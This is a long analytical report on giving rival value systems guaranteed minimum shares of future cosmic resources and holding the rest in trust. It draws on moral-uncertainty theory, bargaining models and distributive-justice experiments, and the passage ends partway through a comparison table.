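# Guaranteed minimum shares of the future's resources for rival value systems, with the remainder held in trust

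## What the scheme is and what has to be decided

A guaranteed-minimum scheme divides the long-run future's resources, chiefly the matter and energy of other stars and galaxies, among people who disagree about what those resources are for. Every value system the scheme recognises receives a small share at once and keeps it, whatever anyone decides later. Trustees hold the rest until people understand moral questions better, and then allocate it.

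A *value system* here is a view about what makes the future good that could direct the use of resources. Total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them, is one example, and a religious tradition can be another. A *recognised* value system is listed on the scheme's register, and its guaranteed share is its *floor*. The floors together make up the *floor pool*, a fraction F of total resources. The remaining fraction, 1 − F, is the *residual*.

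The case for such a scheme starts from moral uncertainty, which is doubt about what matters rather than about what will happen. Someone certain which value system was correct would have little reason to set one up. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* illustrates this doubt with a diner choosing between foie gras and tofu. She believes that animal suffering does not matter, but she is not quite sure. If it does matter, she is required to eat the tofu, and if it does not, she may eat either. Given her doubt, ordering the foie gras is in a sense wrong, even though she thinks it is probably harmless.

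Philosophers measure such doubt with *credence*, the probability that a decision-maker gives to a value system's being correct. Lloyd's main case is an investment banker who plans to give away most of her lifetime earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that puts global health far ahead of other causes, and 40% in a theory that puts future generations far ahead. A rule of following the likeliest theory would send all her money to global health. Lloyd thinks that a 60/40 split is the better answer, and this rule, proportionality, is one candidate for sizing floors. (Readers who doubt that a value system can be correct at all may take credence as the probability that they would endorse the system after careful reflection. The difference matters mostly for how much a long period of reflection can settle.)

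### Why a division may come early and last

Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, according to *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) say that self-replicating probes from Earth could reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars, assuming no other civilisation is in the way. One per cent of the lower figure is tens of thousands of times the number of stars in the Milky Way.

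Nobody can collect these resources today, but the argument for settling terms early is that the opportunity might arrive quickly. Bostrom and colleagues expect the technology for such probes to mature within some years of strongly superintelligent AI, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in all areas. Forethought adds that a country or company that gathered enough energy in space, perhaps a billion times the sunlight that falls on the Earth, could outgrow its rivals without military action. How resources were divided or seized at that point might set the pattern for everything afterward. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore lists the legal framework for property claims on offworld resources among the institutions to start designing early.

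Undoing a division would be hard mainly because of distance. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers an aggressor who conquers an occupied galaxy. The neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to learn of the conquest and prepare a response, and each would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the response to others. If defending a star system is easier than attacking it, which is an open question, the aggressor would keep the galaxy. Distance also makes ordinary contracts hard to enforce. A party on Earth who had traded favours with a party in the Andromeda galaxy might learn of a default two million years late, having kept its own side of the bargain throughout. The essay proposes putting an incorruptible AI enforcer on every probe before it leaves. This would make enforcement possible but would also make the rules chosen before launch matter even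 more, so the essay suggests delaying the launches until people have reflected on those rules.

An opposing view is that early divisions would not hold. *On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on property after the arrival of superintelligence, argues that it would be "incredibly weird" for property rights to survive, because they rest on violence and power and amount in practice to entries in government databases, which an AI much more powerful than any government would have no reason to respect. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay about giving different regions of space to different values, makes the less drastic argument that a party will try to take a resource if it comes to care about it more than it did when it signed the agreement. Both points count against guaranteed minimum shares, but also against a trust, which is another legal claim that somebody has to enforce. Anyone convinced by this view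 should therefore doubt full division, full deferral and the mixture of the two, and should worry first about who will hold power.

### Between dividing everything and deferring everything

Full division hands out all the resources at the start. *Splitting the Sun Equally* considers this for a single star. Each person gets an equal share of the Sun's energy, which is far more than anyone could use up in personal luxury, and people direct their shares towards large projects they favour. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation for how the world should handle superintelligence, describes division on a larger scale. In its epilogue, people hold claims on cosmic resources and may sell them. A critical essay, *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, objects that the wealthy would buy up the claims and that wealth differences from before advanced AI would become permanent.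 The essay compares the arrangement to the privatisation of Russian state companies after the Soviet Union fell, when ordinary people received shares, mostly sold them cheaply, and saw control pass to a few owners within a decade.

That objection concerns fairness between people, but full division among value systems would also make today's errors permanent. If we learn in two centuries that a neglected view was right about, say, the moral standing of digital minds, no resources will be left to give to that view.

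Deferral avoids this and may be the more common instinct. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a widely held view that long-lasting agreements should wait until after an intelligence explosion (a burst of very fast progress driven by AI) and a long period of reflection. The essay then argues that waiting rules out some bargains, because they are only possible while nobody knows how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner can insure a house against a lightning strike only before it happens.

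The essay's main example has two great powers, the United States and China, each with an even chance of becoming dominant. Each controls 10 units of resources now. The winner would control 10,000 and the loser would fall to 1. Suppose each side has logarithmic utility, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. An even gamble between 10,000 units and 1 is then worth the same as a certain √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units. An agreement to share equally would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much. The likely winner has less to gain from a deal as the outcome becomes clearer. On the same assumptions, a power with more than about a 92% chance of winning would refuse an even split, and a power that had already won would have no reason to make a deal.

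The adherents of a value system are in a similar position. They do not know whether people who share their outlook will be in charge when the allocation happens, or whether moral inquiry will show that they were right. A floor insures them against getting nothing, but in exchange they give up part of what they would have held if everything had gone their way.

Bostrom and colleagues argue for a guaranteed minimum on different grounds. In a world of extreme wealth, they argue, it might hardly matter whether a very rich state gives away 0.1%, 1% or 10% of its income, as long as it does not give 0%. They call the corresponding ideal *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. Under this ideal, values that need few resources, and that meet little opposition apart from the resources they use, should get the small fraction that would satisfy them. One of their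 grounds is moral uncertainty, since a dominant actor who gives such a value even a modest chance of being right can honour it with a trivial share of its resources. This argument does not depend on anyone's fear of losing, so it would still apply after the insurance argument no longer did.

The residual, by contrast, keeps room to learn. Trustees who hold 80% of the resources can still respond if a value system gains or loses support among careful people, or if a wholly new one appears. How much they would learn is disputed. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that reflection will lead people to agree, even with the help of superintelligent advisers. People may agree on moral questions today only because they have not reflected much yet, just as two walkers who leave the same spot must still be close together after ten metres but could be far apart after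 a hundred miles. According to the essay, agreement is even less likely if there are no moral facts to converge on. Trustees who waited for consensus could then wait forever, so the residual needs a release rule that does not require it.

Combining guaranteed minimum shares with a trust also has some of the faults of each alternative. Some of the guaranteed shares will go to value systems that later look mistaken, and nobody can take them back. The remainder is a very large prize for whoever gains control of the trust.

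### Linear and saturating value systems

How much a floor is worth to a value system depends on how its satisfaction grows with resources. For a *linear* value system, twice the resources are twice as good, without limit. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, since twice as many galaxies could hold twice as many happy lives. A *saturating* value system gets nearly all it wants from a small amount. For example, a religion that cares about sacred places such as Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges would gain almost nothing from a second galaxy.

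*Stratified Utopia* offers a rough test, which is to imagine learning that the universe is ten times larger than anyone thought. The author finds that this makes no difference to how much they value weekend parties, but it would be good news for a value that scales with resources. The author concedes that introspection about something so abstract might be unreliable.

When the two types meet, both can do very well. In an example from Forethought, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into the society they want, total utilitarians get all the other accessible galaxies, and each group gets a future close to the best it could hope for. *Stratified Utopia* describes a similar compromise as a 99-to-1 split between far and near resources.

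The distinction also determines which value systems gain most from insurance. A linear system values an even chance of controlling everything exactly as much as a guaranteed half, so a floor of 1% is a poor substitute for that gamble. A saturating system that gets 99% of what it wants from 1% of the resources would get only about half of what it wants, on average, from the same gamble, so it should strongly prefer the floor. These preferences follow from the definitions alone. Floors therefore mainly insure saturating systems, while a linear system mainly wants a good claim on the residual.

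### Where the parts come from

Work on moral uncertainty supplies credences and the idea, as in Lloyd's approach, that a morally uncertain agent might give each theory its own budget. Bargaining theory supplies a picture of moral theories as negotiators. In a version by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, which they tentatively reject, a theory has more leverage the more credence the decision-maker gives it. Fair division, a field shared by mathematics and economics, studies how to divide a good among claimants who value different parts of it, and includes the idea of guaranteeing each claimant a minimum by that claimant's own measure. The literature on moral trade contributes the point that people with different values can strike bargains that each side thinks improve the world, as when one person agrees to start recycling if another stops dropping litter.

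The grant-maker Open Philanthropy also set a loose precedent while working out how to split its capital into buckets under different worldviews. It expected to at least maintain its existing commitment to farm animal welfare, and left open whether and by how much to increase it.

No published proposal appears to combine all the parts of the scheme. Bostrom and colleagues include the floor and apply it to values as well as to people, but they don't discuss holding the remainder in trust. The closest thing to a residual comes from a supplement to *AI 2040* on the governance of space. According to *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, the supplement raises the possibility of releasing resources in tenths, with one tenth at the start, another after a hundred years, a third tenth after a thousand, and further tenths later still. The critic's own version would allot everything within 1,000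 light-years now and leave each further shell of that thickness to a later competition or civic process. That sphere lies well inside the Milky Way, so the critic's version would allot a vanishingly small fraction at the start, compared with the supplement's tenth. Both versions keep something back for later, but their shares go to people, and neither has a register of value systems or a floor for each. The supplement's stages also depend on the date rather than on what people have learned by then.

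This report therefore builds its scheme, which combines a register, permanent floors and a trust, from these parts. Claims below about how the scheme would behave are inferences from its definitions unless attributed to a named author.

### A running example and the decisions in order

Four value systems will be used to test each choice. All the figures are invented. The credences are those of one imaginary decision-maker, who founds the scheme. The last column gives each system's *headcount* (the number of people, or other beings who count, who hold it) as a share of all adherents.

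| Value system | Type | Credence | Share of adherents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the greatest total welfare | Linear | 50% | 5% |
| B: flourishing human societies near home | Saturating | 30% | 60% |
| C: a religious tradition tied to places on Earth | Saturating | 15% | 34% |
| D: a small new movement | Unspecified | 5% | 1% |

The floor pool is 20% of total resources, leaving a residual of 80%. The figures are deliberately chosen so that credence does not match headcount. A has half the credence but 5% of the adherents, while B and C together have 94% of the adherents but less than half the credence. D is included because any real register would have to deal with newcomers whose prospects are hard to judge.

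The founder must first decide how large the floor pool should be. The definitions don't favour 20% over 2% or 60%, and the answer depends on how the value of insurance compares with the value of learning. The founder must then divide the pool among the four systems. Floors could be set equally, by credence, by headcount, or by some mixture of these. The choice matters a great deal for A, whose claim is ten times larger by credence than by headcount.

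A floor that looks generous may still fail the system it is for. C wants particular places on Earth, and no quantity of distant stars will replace them. So the founder has to check what each floor consists of as well as how large it is, and may then have to revise the sizes.

The terms of the trust must also specify who holds the residual, what would justify releasing it, and how a floor affects a later award. Under an *additive rule*, a system keeps its floor in addition to whatever it receives from the residual, while under an *advance rule*, the floor counts towards what the system turns out to be owed.

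The last decision is what counts as one value system on the register. If every entry receives a floor, the adherents of B have a reason to register as several slightly different systems, one for each vision of a flourishing society, and collect several floors. The founder needs a test that prevents this *splitting* without excluding a movement like D, which may at first look like a fragment of something older.

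## Deciding how much to hand out now and how much to hold back

Once the founder hands resources out, nobody can redirect them after learning something new. If she holds them back, she has to trust that they will still be there later. An example with two value systems is enough to compare these drawbacks. Suppose the founder has 60% credence in system X and 40% in system Y, the same odds as Lloyd's banker. Both are linear, exactly one is correct, and the founder wants as much as possible to go to the correct one.

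### The break-even risk

If she divides everything now in proportion to her credence in each system, X gets 60% and Y gets 40%. X has a 60% chance of being the correct system and Y has a 40% chance, so the correct system's expected share is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%.

Now suppose she holds everything back, and reflection eventually shows which system is correct. The trustees then give that system everything they hold. Let p be the chance that somebody seizes or squanders the residual before then. The correct system's expected share is 1 − p, which is more than the 52% it would expect from immediate division as long as p is below 48%. A founder who put the chance of losing the residual at 40% should still prefer the trust.

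That limit assumes that reflection settles the question completely. Suppose it only moves the founder's credences to 90/10 or 10/90. Dividing by credence then gives the correct system an expected 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% in either case. Holding back is better only if (1 − p) × 0.82 is more than 0.52, so the limit on p falls to about 37%. If the founder learns nothing from reflection, the later division is no better than the early one, and any risk of loss is a reason to divide now.

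p should cover only the dangers that threaten the residual but not the floors. A new power that ignores every property claim would wipe out both, so that risk doesn't affect the comparison between them. For example, if a founder thinks the floors have a 50% chance of surviving and the residual has a 40% chance, the residual is four-fifths as likely to survive as the floors, and p is 20%.

More disagreement makes learning more valuable. In the running example, with credences of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, dividing the resources immediately gives the correct system an expected share of 36.5%. With full learning, the founder could therefore accept a risk of up to 63.5%.

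However, if the founder cared only about the correct system's expected share, she would give everything to X instead of dividing in proportion. The correct system's expected share would then be 60%, and the trust does better than this only if p is below 40%, even with full learning. Dividing in proportion lowers the expected share by eight percentage points, so anyone who favours it must have another reason, such as not wanting to leave the correct system with nothing.

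### Why linear systems give an all-or-nothing answer

The founder doesn't have to choose between dividing everything and holding everything. But as long as both systems are linear, a mixture is never better than the better of the two extremes. With the weaker kind of learning, the correct system's expected share is

0.52 × F + 0.82 × (1 − p) × (1 − F).

This is a straight line in F, so its highest point is at one end. If p is 30%, each unit held back is worth 0.574 and each unit handed out is worth 0.52, so the best floor pool is zero. If p is 50%, each unit held back is worth only 0.41, so the founder should hand out everything. Choosing the wrong size for the floor pool can make little difference. At a 30% risk, a floor pool of 20% gives the correct system 56.3%, compared with 57.4% for full deferral.

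The result also assumes that p stays the same however much the trust holds. This may be false, since a larger residual is a more attractive target. Suppose that learning is complete and that the chance of loss is proportional to the share the trust holds, reaching 40% if it holds everything. The best plan is then to hold back 60% and hand out 40%, which gives the correct system an expected 66.4%, compared with 60% if the trust held everything. So security risks can be a reason for a moderate floor pool even among linear systems, but better protection for the trust would weaken that reason.

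### How saturating systems change the answer

Once some value systems saturate, an intermediate F can be the best choice, because a small floor already gives those systems most of the value they can get. The running example shows how.

System A's satisfaction is linear in resources. As a crude approximation, suppose that B, C and D are each fully satisfied by 1% of total resources and proportionally less satisfied by smaller amounts. Floors are proportional to credence, so a pool of 20% gives A 10%, B 6%, C 3% and D 1%. The residual has a 30% chance of disappearing. If it survives, the trustees learn which system is correct and give it the whole residual. The table shows the correct system's expected satisfaction, where 100% means fully satisfied.

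| Floor pool (F) | Expected satisfaction of the correct system |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% |
| 2% | 76.7% |
| 6.7% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 83.0% |
| 60% | 79.0% |
| 100% | 75.0% |

The best pool here is 6.7%, where C's floor reaches 1%. With no floors, C gets nothing if the residual disappears. A floor of 1% removes that danger, and A loses very little. Beyond 6.7%, only D gains from a larger pool, and at 5% credence its gain is too small to make up for A's loss.

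Raising the pool from 6.7% to 20% loses only a third of a percentage point, while cutting it to 2% loses more than six. A founder who is unsure what the saturating systems need should therefore err towards a larger pool. On the same assumptions, the best pool stays at 6.7% for any risk of loss between about 8% and 33%. It is 20% for risks between 33% and 50%, and above 50% the founder should hand out everything.

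These numbers assume that fully satisfying C, if C is correct, is worth as much as fully satisfying A, if A is correct. A total utilitarian could object that far more is at stake if A is correct, because happiness across billions of galaxies vastly outweighs the care of a few holy places. If the founder counts A's satisfaction ten times as heavily, the best pool shrinks to 3.3%, and above about 35 times it is zero. Philosophers have no agreed way to compare stakes between moral theories, so the founder can't simply dismiss this objection. It is probably the largest source of doubt about any particular value of F.

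### What abundance adds

Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar preference for a small, secure minimum by thinking about public policy, though they don't recommend an amount. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift people's priorities, whatever those priorities were, and they identify several pressures towards sharing in how resources are allocated.

One is that resources become so plentiful that a small fraction buys a great deal. They estimate that if the world economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings larger, 5% of output could give every person $40,000 a year, along with excellent healthcare and other services. A guaranteed income would then be easier to defend than it is today, when a similar policy would pay much less, take a larger share of output and discourage more people from working.

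They make the same point about values with the example of a planner who cares mostly about consumers' wish for cheap meat and only slightly about animals. When the economy is small, the planner permits factory farming. Once the economy has grown enough, even this slight concern leads the planner to discourage factory farming, which a planner with no concern for animals would never do. The example supports their ideal of epsilon-magnanimity and a floor pool that is small and certain, which matches the pattern in the table.

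It also matters who supplies the generosity. A footnote describes two ways of securing it: many actors with different values could each keep some influence, or a single dominant actor could happen to be generous. Floors rely on the first, while full deferral relies on the second because it would leave a saturating system dependent on the trustees' goodwill.

Two of their other criteria support handing something out early for reasons unrelated to learning. *Universal benefit* requires that everyone exposed to the risks of superintelligent AI share in the gains. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the danger. Her claim to compensation doesn't depend on anyone's credence in her moral views, so the prospect of discoveries in moral philosophy is no reason to make her wait. (A scheme whose floors go to value systems might give her nothing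 unless a recognised system spends its floor on people like her.) *Continuity* requires enough stability for people to make and keep bargains, and it counts against needlessly concentrating wealth and power or reshuffling who holds them. A trust holding 80% of all resources is an extreme concentration, even if its terms restrain the trustees.

These criteria leave out the value of waiting. A scheme would satisfy them if it handed out the saturating systems' small shares and then gave the rest to A at once. The case for holding back a residual has to rest on the expected gain from learning, and people disagree about how large that gain is and who will receive it.

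### Who should expect to gain from waiting

The choice of F shouldn't change the total a neutral observer expects each system to receive, if the floors follow present credences, the residual follows later credences, and nobody loses the residual in the meantime. This is because unbiased credences don't drift in a predictable direction. If the founder could foresee that reflection would on average raise her credence in X from 60% to 70%, she would already have grounds for 70% and should move there now.

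In the two-system example with weaker learning, her credence in X must rise to 90% with probability 0.625 and fall to 10% with probability 0.375, because only those odds average out to 60%. X's expected total is then

0.6 × F + (0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1) × (1 − F) = 0.6.

F has dropped out. If the residual might be lost, every system's expected total shrinks by the same proportion, so waiting still favours nobody.

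If the residual survives, waiting raises the correct system's expected share from 52% to 82%, as found earlier, but leaves X's expected share at 60%. This is because waiting shifts X's resources from the case where X is incorrect to the case where it is correct. With immediate division, X gets 60% in both cases. With waiting, X gets an expected 85% if it is correct and 22.5% if it is not, which average to 60% at the founder's present credence.

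The adherents of X don't share that credence. Suppose they are 95% sure that X is correct and agree with the founder about how well reflection tracks the truth. They then expect about 82% of a surviving residual, while equally confident adherents of Y expect about 74%. These shares add up to 156%, so at least one group will get less than it expects. Even so, each group prefers the residual to immediate division as long as p is below about 27% for X's adherents and 46% for Y's. Y's adherents can accept more risk because they are the minority and would get less from immediate division.

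Opponents who are sure of their own views may therefore agree to hold back a large share more easily than people who doubt theirs. Such an agreement is fragile because each side expects reflection to favor it, and they cannot all be right. A side that sees reflection going against it will have a motive to break the terms.

Adherents who expect to lose will want large floors, even if they don't doubt their own view. C's adherents might believe that their tradition is true but that trustees trained in secular philosophy will never recognise this. If they expect 2% of the residual where the founder's credence would give them 15%, they will see each extra unit in the floor pool as a gain. But C needs so little that a modest floor would probably satisfy them. Adherents of a linear system who had the same fear would press for the largest F they could get.

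Some evidence suggests that adherents are right to expect reflection to strengthen their own convictions, but perhaps wrong to expect it to persuade others. In *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*, Kurschilgen (2023) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants could pursue either equality or efficiency as an ideal of fairness. He prompted some of them to state their moral views from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which position they would occupy. According to UniDistance's summary of the project, *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile*, this reflection made people less selfish but pushed their judgments further apart, toward the ideals they already held, and a wish to conform with their peers didn't reduce the effect. A laboratory prompt is a very weak substitute for centuries of inquiry, but the result counts against the assumption of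 full learning, and so supports a lower limit on p.

### What people choose when they do not know where they will land

Researchers have tested whether people facing an uncertain share choose a guaranteed minimum, though the experiments involved incomes rather than value systems. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people behind a veil of ignorance would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, while the economist John Harsanyi argued that they would choose the highest average. To test these predictions, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, gave groups of students both options and some compromises. The groups were able to reach consensus, and they overwhelmingly preferred to maximise average income subject to a guaranteed minimum.

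Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, brought together 98 experiments at the universities of Manitoba, Maryland, Florida State and Warsaw. In the basic design, five students read about four principles:

- maximise the lowest income;
- maximise the average income;
- maximise the average, but guarantee everyone a stated minimum;
- maximise the average, but limit the gap between richest and poorest.

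The students ranked the principles and had to pass a test on them. A sample problem illustrated the stakes with two distributions, one giving the poorest class $15,000 and the richest $21,000, the other giving them $12,000 and $32,000. Each student then made four choices alone. After each choice, the student drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned an income class and a payment of $1 for every $10,000 of income, and it showed what the student would have earned under each of the other principles.

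Each group then had to agree on a principle for a final, larger payment, without seeing the distributions it would apply to. Groups discussed the choice for about 25 minutes on average and had to settle it by unanimous secret ballot. If a group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 78% chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average without one, and one chose to maximise the lowest income. Seven groups failed to reach a required unanimous decision, all of them in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly ended the session at the first impasse. The other 76 groups that needed unanimity all reached it through discussion.

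The students' reasons resemble the argument for small floors. One wanted everyone to have "the basic things. After that I don't really care." Others worried that a high minimum would discourage work, or disliked any limit on what they themselves might earn. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished insurance against calamity from Rawls's principle. A householder buys fire insurance to rule out ruin, and someone who wants only that has no reason to give up large gains in other outcomes to make the worst one a little better.

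The groups agreed much less on how high the minimum should be. The 61 groups that named a figure chose minimums from $2,000 to $24,000, with a median of $12,000. Averages ranged from about $10,300 to $11,300 at the three North American sites, compared with $19,733 in Poland. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that members' general attitudes to redistribution and location together accounted for 57% of the variation. They treat the level as the outcome of bargaining between people with different values. If the same holds for value systems, a founder could expect wide support for having floors but a hard argument over F.

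Other studies mostly agree. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991), in *Principles of Distributive Justice*, ran the Polish replication and report the same favourite principle, with Rawls's ranked lowest, but *Choosing Justice* includes the same Polish data, so this is not independent confirmation. Wolf and Lenger (2013), in *Choosing Inequality*, found in a related experiment that people generally accepted stark inequality as long as there was a strong income floor. The exception is *Making the Veil of Ignorance Work* (2021), a set of online survey experiments in which ordinary people supported Rawls's principle, though not for Rawls's reasons. The popularity of a floor with freedom above it may therefore depend partly on the method, such as whether people discuss the question face to face.

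The results support floors for saturating systems more strongly than floors for linear ones. Extra money matters less to people the more they have, so the students' guaranteed minimum protected them where money matters most. B and C resemble the students in this way, but A does not, so nothing in the experiments suggests that A's adherents should give up resources in exchange for a guaranteed minimum.

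The students also didn't know what position they would end up in, whereas adherents know which system they hold. Czarnik (2006), in *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest*, compared people's fairness judgments behind a veil with their behaviour under actual inequality, and found that the vast majority tended to abandon the fairness norm when their own money was at stake. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, conclude from a survey of the literature that preferences behind a veil differ from those that people hold in other positions. Adherents are still behind a thinner veil, because they don't know how reflection will turn out, but as the 156% shows, many of them will be confident that they do.

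The students also had no option to wait. Each group's principle governed the whole payment, so the experiments can't show how much people would hold back in the hope of learning more. When the students argued about the minimum, they could appeal to the price of food and shelter, and in North America they settled near a hypothetical poverty line of $10,000. Value systems have no poverty line, and the nearest equivalent is the amount above which extra resources have no value under a saturating system. The 1% in the example was only a guess at that amount.

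## Sizing floors by credence

If floors are proportional to credence, a floor pool of 20% gives A, B, C and D floors of 10%, 6%, 3% and 1% of total resources. A larger pool would raise all four, but A's would still be ten times D's.

### Why divide in proportion

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend the rule with the example of Jane, who wants to give away her fortune. Under one moral theory she takes seriously, she should pay for deworming pills for children abroad, and under another she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money according to her credence in each theory, and they expect many people to agree. Some large donors already seem to give this way, including Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised billions of dollars.

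They also find a split attractive in this case because soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming, and because the stakes are high under both theories. The first condition usually holds for floors, since A's use of one galaxy doesn't affect B's use of another, though some systems might spend their shares cancelling each other's work. The second is doubtful for C, because almost everything its adherents care about is on Earth.

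Lloyd offers a more general argument, the property rights theory, which treats each moral theory as an owner in a small economy. Each owner starts with a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory, and may spend it or trade it. The decision-maker should then do whatever the owners would do after trading. Lloyd justifies this by comparing moral uncertainty to scarcity. A society with too few resources to satisfy everyone's wishes can give people fair initial holdings and let them trade, and trades between well-informed people leave both sides better off by their own standards.

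On this view, 10, 6, 3 and 1 points are only starting positions. B's representatives could trade three of their six points to A for a promise about how A's adherents will behave near Earth. Kaczmarek and colleagues build a similar "moral marketplace", which departs from proportional shares only when the theories' representatives would all accept the change.

The comparison with markets supports ownership and trade better than it supports these particular shares, because people can trade from any starting distribution, including an equal one. The further claim that credence makes the starting distribution fair rests mostly on judgments about cases like Jane's.

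### What other rules do with the same money

Lloyd's banker, whose credence is split 60/40 between global health and future generations, could follow her favourite theory, the one in which she has the highest credence. Global health would then get everything, even if her credence in it were only 51%.

This rule can go badly wrong when credence is spread across many theories. Lloyd imagines someone with 1% credence in each of 98 theories, all of which rank the same option best and the same option worst. She has 2% credence in one more theory, which swaps the two. That theory is her favourite, so the rule picks the option she is 98% sure is worst.

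A more popular rule among philosophers is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An action's *choiceworthiness* is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a given theory. The rule multiplies each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total. It treats moral uncertainty the way most people would treat uncertainty about facts.

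To apply it to the banker, Lloyd supposes that each theory counts a dollar for its preferred cause as five times as good as a dollar for the other. If she gives h% of her money to global health, the first theory scores the result at 5h + (100 − h) = 100 + 4h. The second scores it at h + 5(100 − h) = 500 − 4h. The expected score is

0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h.

This is 260 if global health gets nothing, 308 if it gets 60% and 340 if it gets everything, so the rule gives it everything. If the second theory's scores were all twice as large, future generations would get everything instead. The rule favours a split only in special cases, such as when returns diminish at the right rate.

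The favourite-theory rule would give A all 20 points in the floor pool and leave the other systems without floors. Expected choiceworthiness gives a less extreme answer because some of the systems saturate. Suppose, as before, that B, C and D each need one point and that fully satisfying any of the four systems counts equally. Ignoring whatever the systems might later get from the residual, a first point raises expected satisfaction by 30 percentage points for B, 15 for C, 5 for D and 0.5 for A. Expected choiceworthiness therefore gives B, C and D one point each and A the other 17. Expected satisfaction is then 58.5%, compared with 55% for proportional floors.

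Proportional floors give B five points more than it needs and C two more. Those seven points would do more good with A if one point is enough, but they are a safety margin if that estimate is too low.

### Whose credence counts

Jane can use her own credences because the money is hers, but the founder is dividing resources that don't belong to her. C's adherents could reasonably ask why their floor should depend on what she happens to believe.

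She could ask a panel of experts instead. Writers on proportionality don't appear to have worked out how a panel should pool its credences, but the method matters. Suppose one of two panellists gives D 9.9% and the other gives it 0.1%. Their average is 5%, which gives D a floor of one point. If the panel instead multiplies the two credences and takes the square root, D gets about 1% and a floor of a fifth of a point. Under the second method, a single panellist who gave D no chance would remove its floor entirely.

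Panellists would also have a reason to exaggerate. On a panel of ten that used ordinary averages, a member with 50% credence in A could report 100% and raise A's average by five percentage points. A's floor would then rise by one point, as much as D's whole floor. People would compete over who sits on the panel too, since ten moral philosophers would probably produce very different floors from ten theologians.

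Floors could also be sized by averaging the public's credences. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, use a related definition for machines that must act ethically, in which a theory's credence is the degree to which a society advocates it. They are concerned, in part, that people will not accept a machine that ignores their views.

The result depends on how confident people are. If everyone is certain of their own system, the average credence in a system is simply its share of adherents. Suppose instead that people put 60% of their credence on their own system and spread the other 40% across all four in the founder's proportions. The floors, in points, would be:

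| Whose credence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The founder's | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| The public's, if everyone is certain | 1 | 12 | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| The public's, if people are less certain | 4.6 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

A's floor varies by a factor of ten without any new evidence about morality. The arguments for proportionality best support using the founder's credences, because they are about how a person should act on her own doubts. She could use a panel's credences instead if she trusted its judgment more than her own. Popularity is weak evidence that a value system is correct. It may still matter for getting people to accept the scheme, but then the founder should count adherents openly instead of calling the result a credence.

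### Floors set by bargaining

Credence could also determine how much bargaining power each theory has, without directly fixing its share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model a decision as a negotiation between the theories that the decision-maker finds credible. Each theory assigns a value to every possible agreement and to a starting point, which is what happens if the talks fail. They then apply a version of the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. For two theories with credences p₁ and p₂, it picks the agreement with the largest value of

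(first theory's gain)^p₁ × (second theory's gain)^p₂,

where each gain is the improvement over the starting point. More credence means a larger exponent, so that theory's gains count for more. An agreement that leaves either theory worse off than the starting point doesn't qualify.

The bargaining between theories is hypothetical, so nobody can observe what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing a starting point that makes the model give satisfactory answers. One candidate is a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals its credence and the winner decides everything. Others are doing nothing and a hypothetical point at which every theory gets its worst available result.

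If both of the banker's theories are linear, the lottery leads to a 60/40 split. Under the first theory, a 60% chance of the whole budget is worth exactly as much as a guaranteed 60% of it, and the same holds for the second theory's 40% chance. Any other split that is better under one theory is worse under the other.

Lloyd then changes one assumption. The global health theory is now averse to risk and values a fraction x of the budget at √x. The whole budget is worth 1 to it, so a 60% chance of winning is worth 0.6. But 36% of the budget for certain is also worth √0.36 = 0.6. The theory would therefore accept as little as 36%, while the other theory, which is still linear, would let it have at most 60%. Within that range, the Nash solution maximises

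(√x − 0.6)^0.6 × (0.6 − x)^0.4,

and the maximum is at x ≈ 0.499. The theory with 60% credence ends up with about half the money. (If the talks start from each theory's worst result, it gets even less, about 43%.)

Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's share should depend on its attitude to risk. For floors this is a serious problem, because the systems with most to gain from insurance are also the ones that would accept the least. In a lottery for the whole floor pool, C would have a 15% chance of getting all it needs. Its representatives would therefore accept 0.15 points for certain. B's would accept 0.3 points and D's 0.05, while A's would insist on at least 10. Applying the Nash solution to all four systems gives the last row of this table, with the other rules for comparison:

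| Rule for dividing 20 points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
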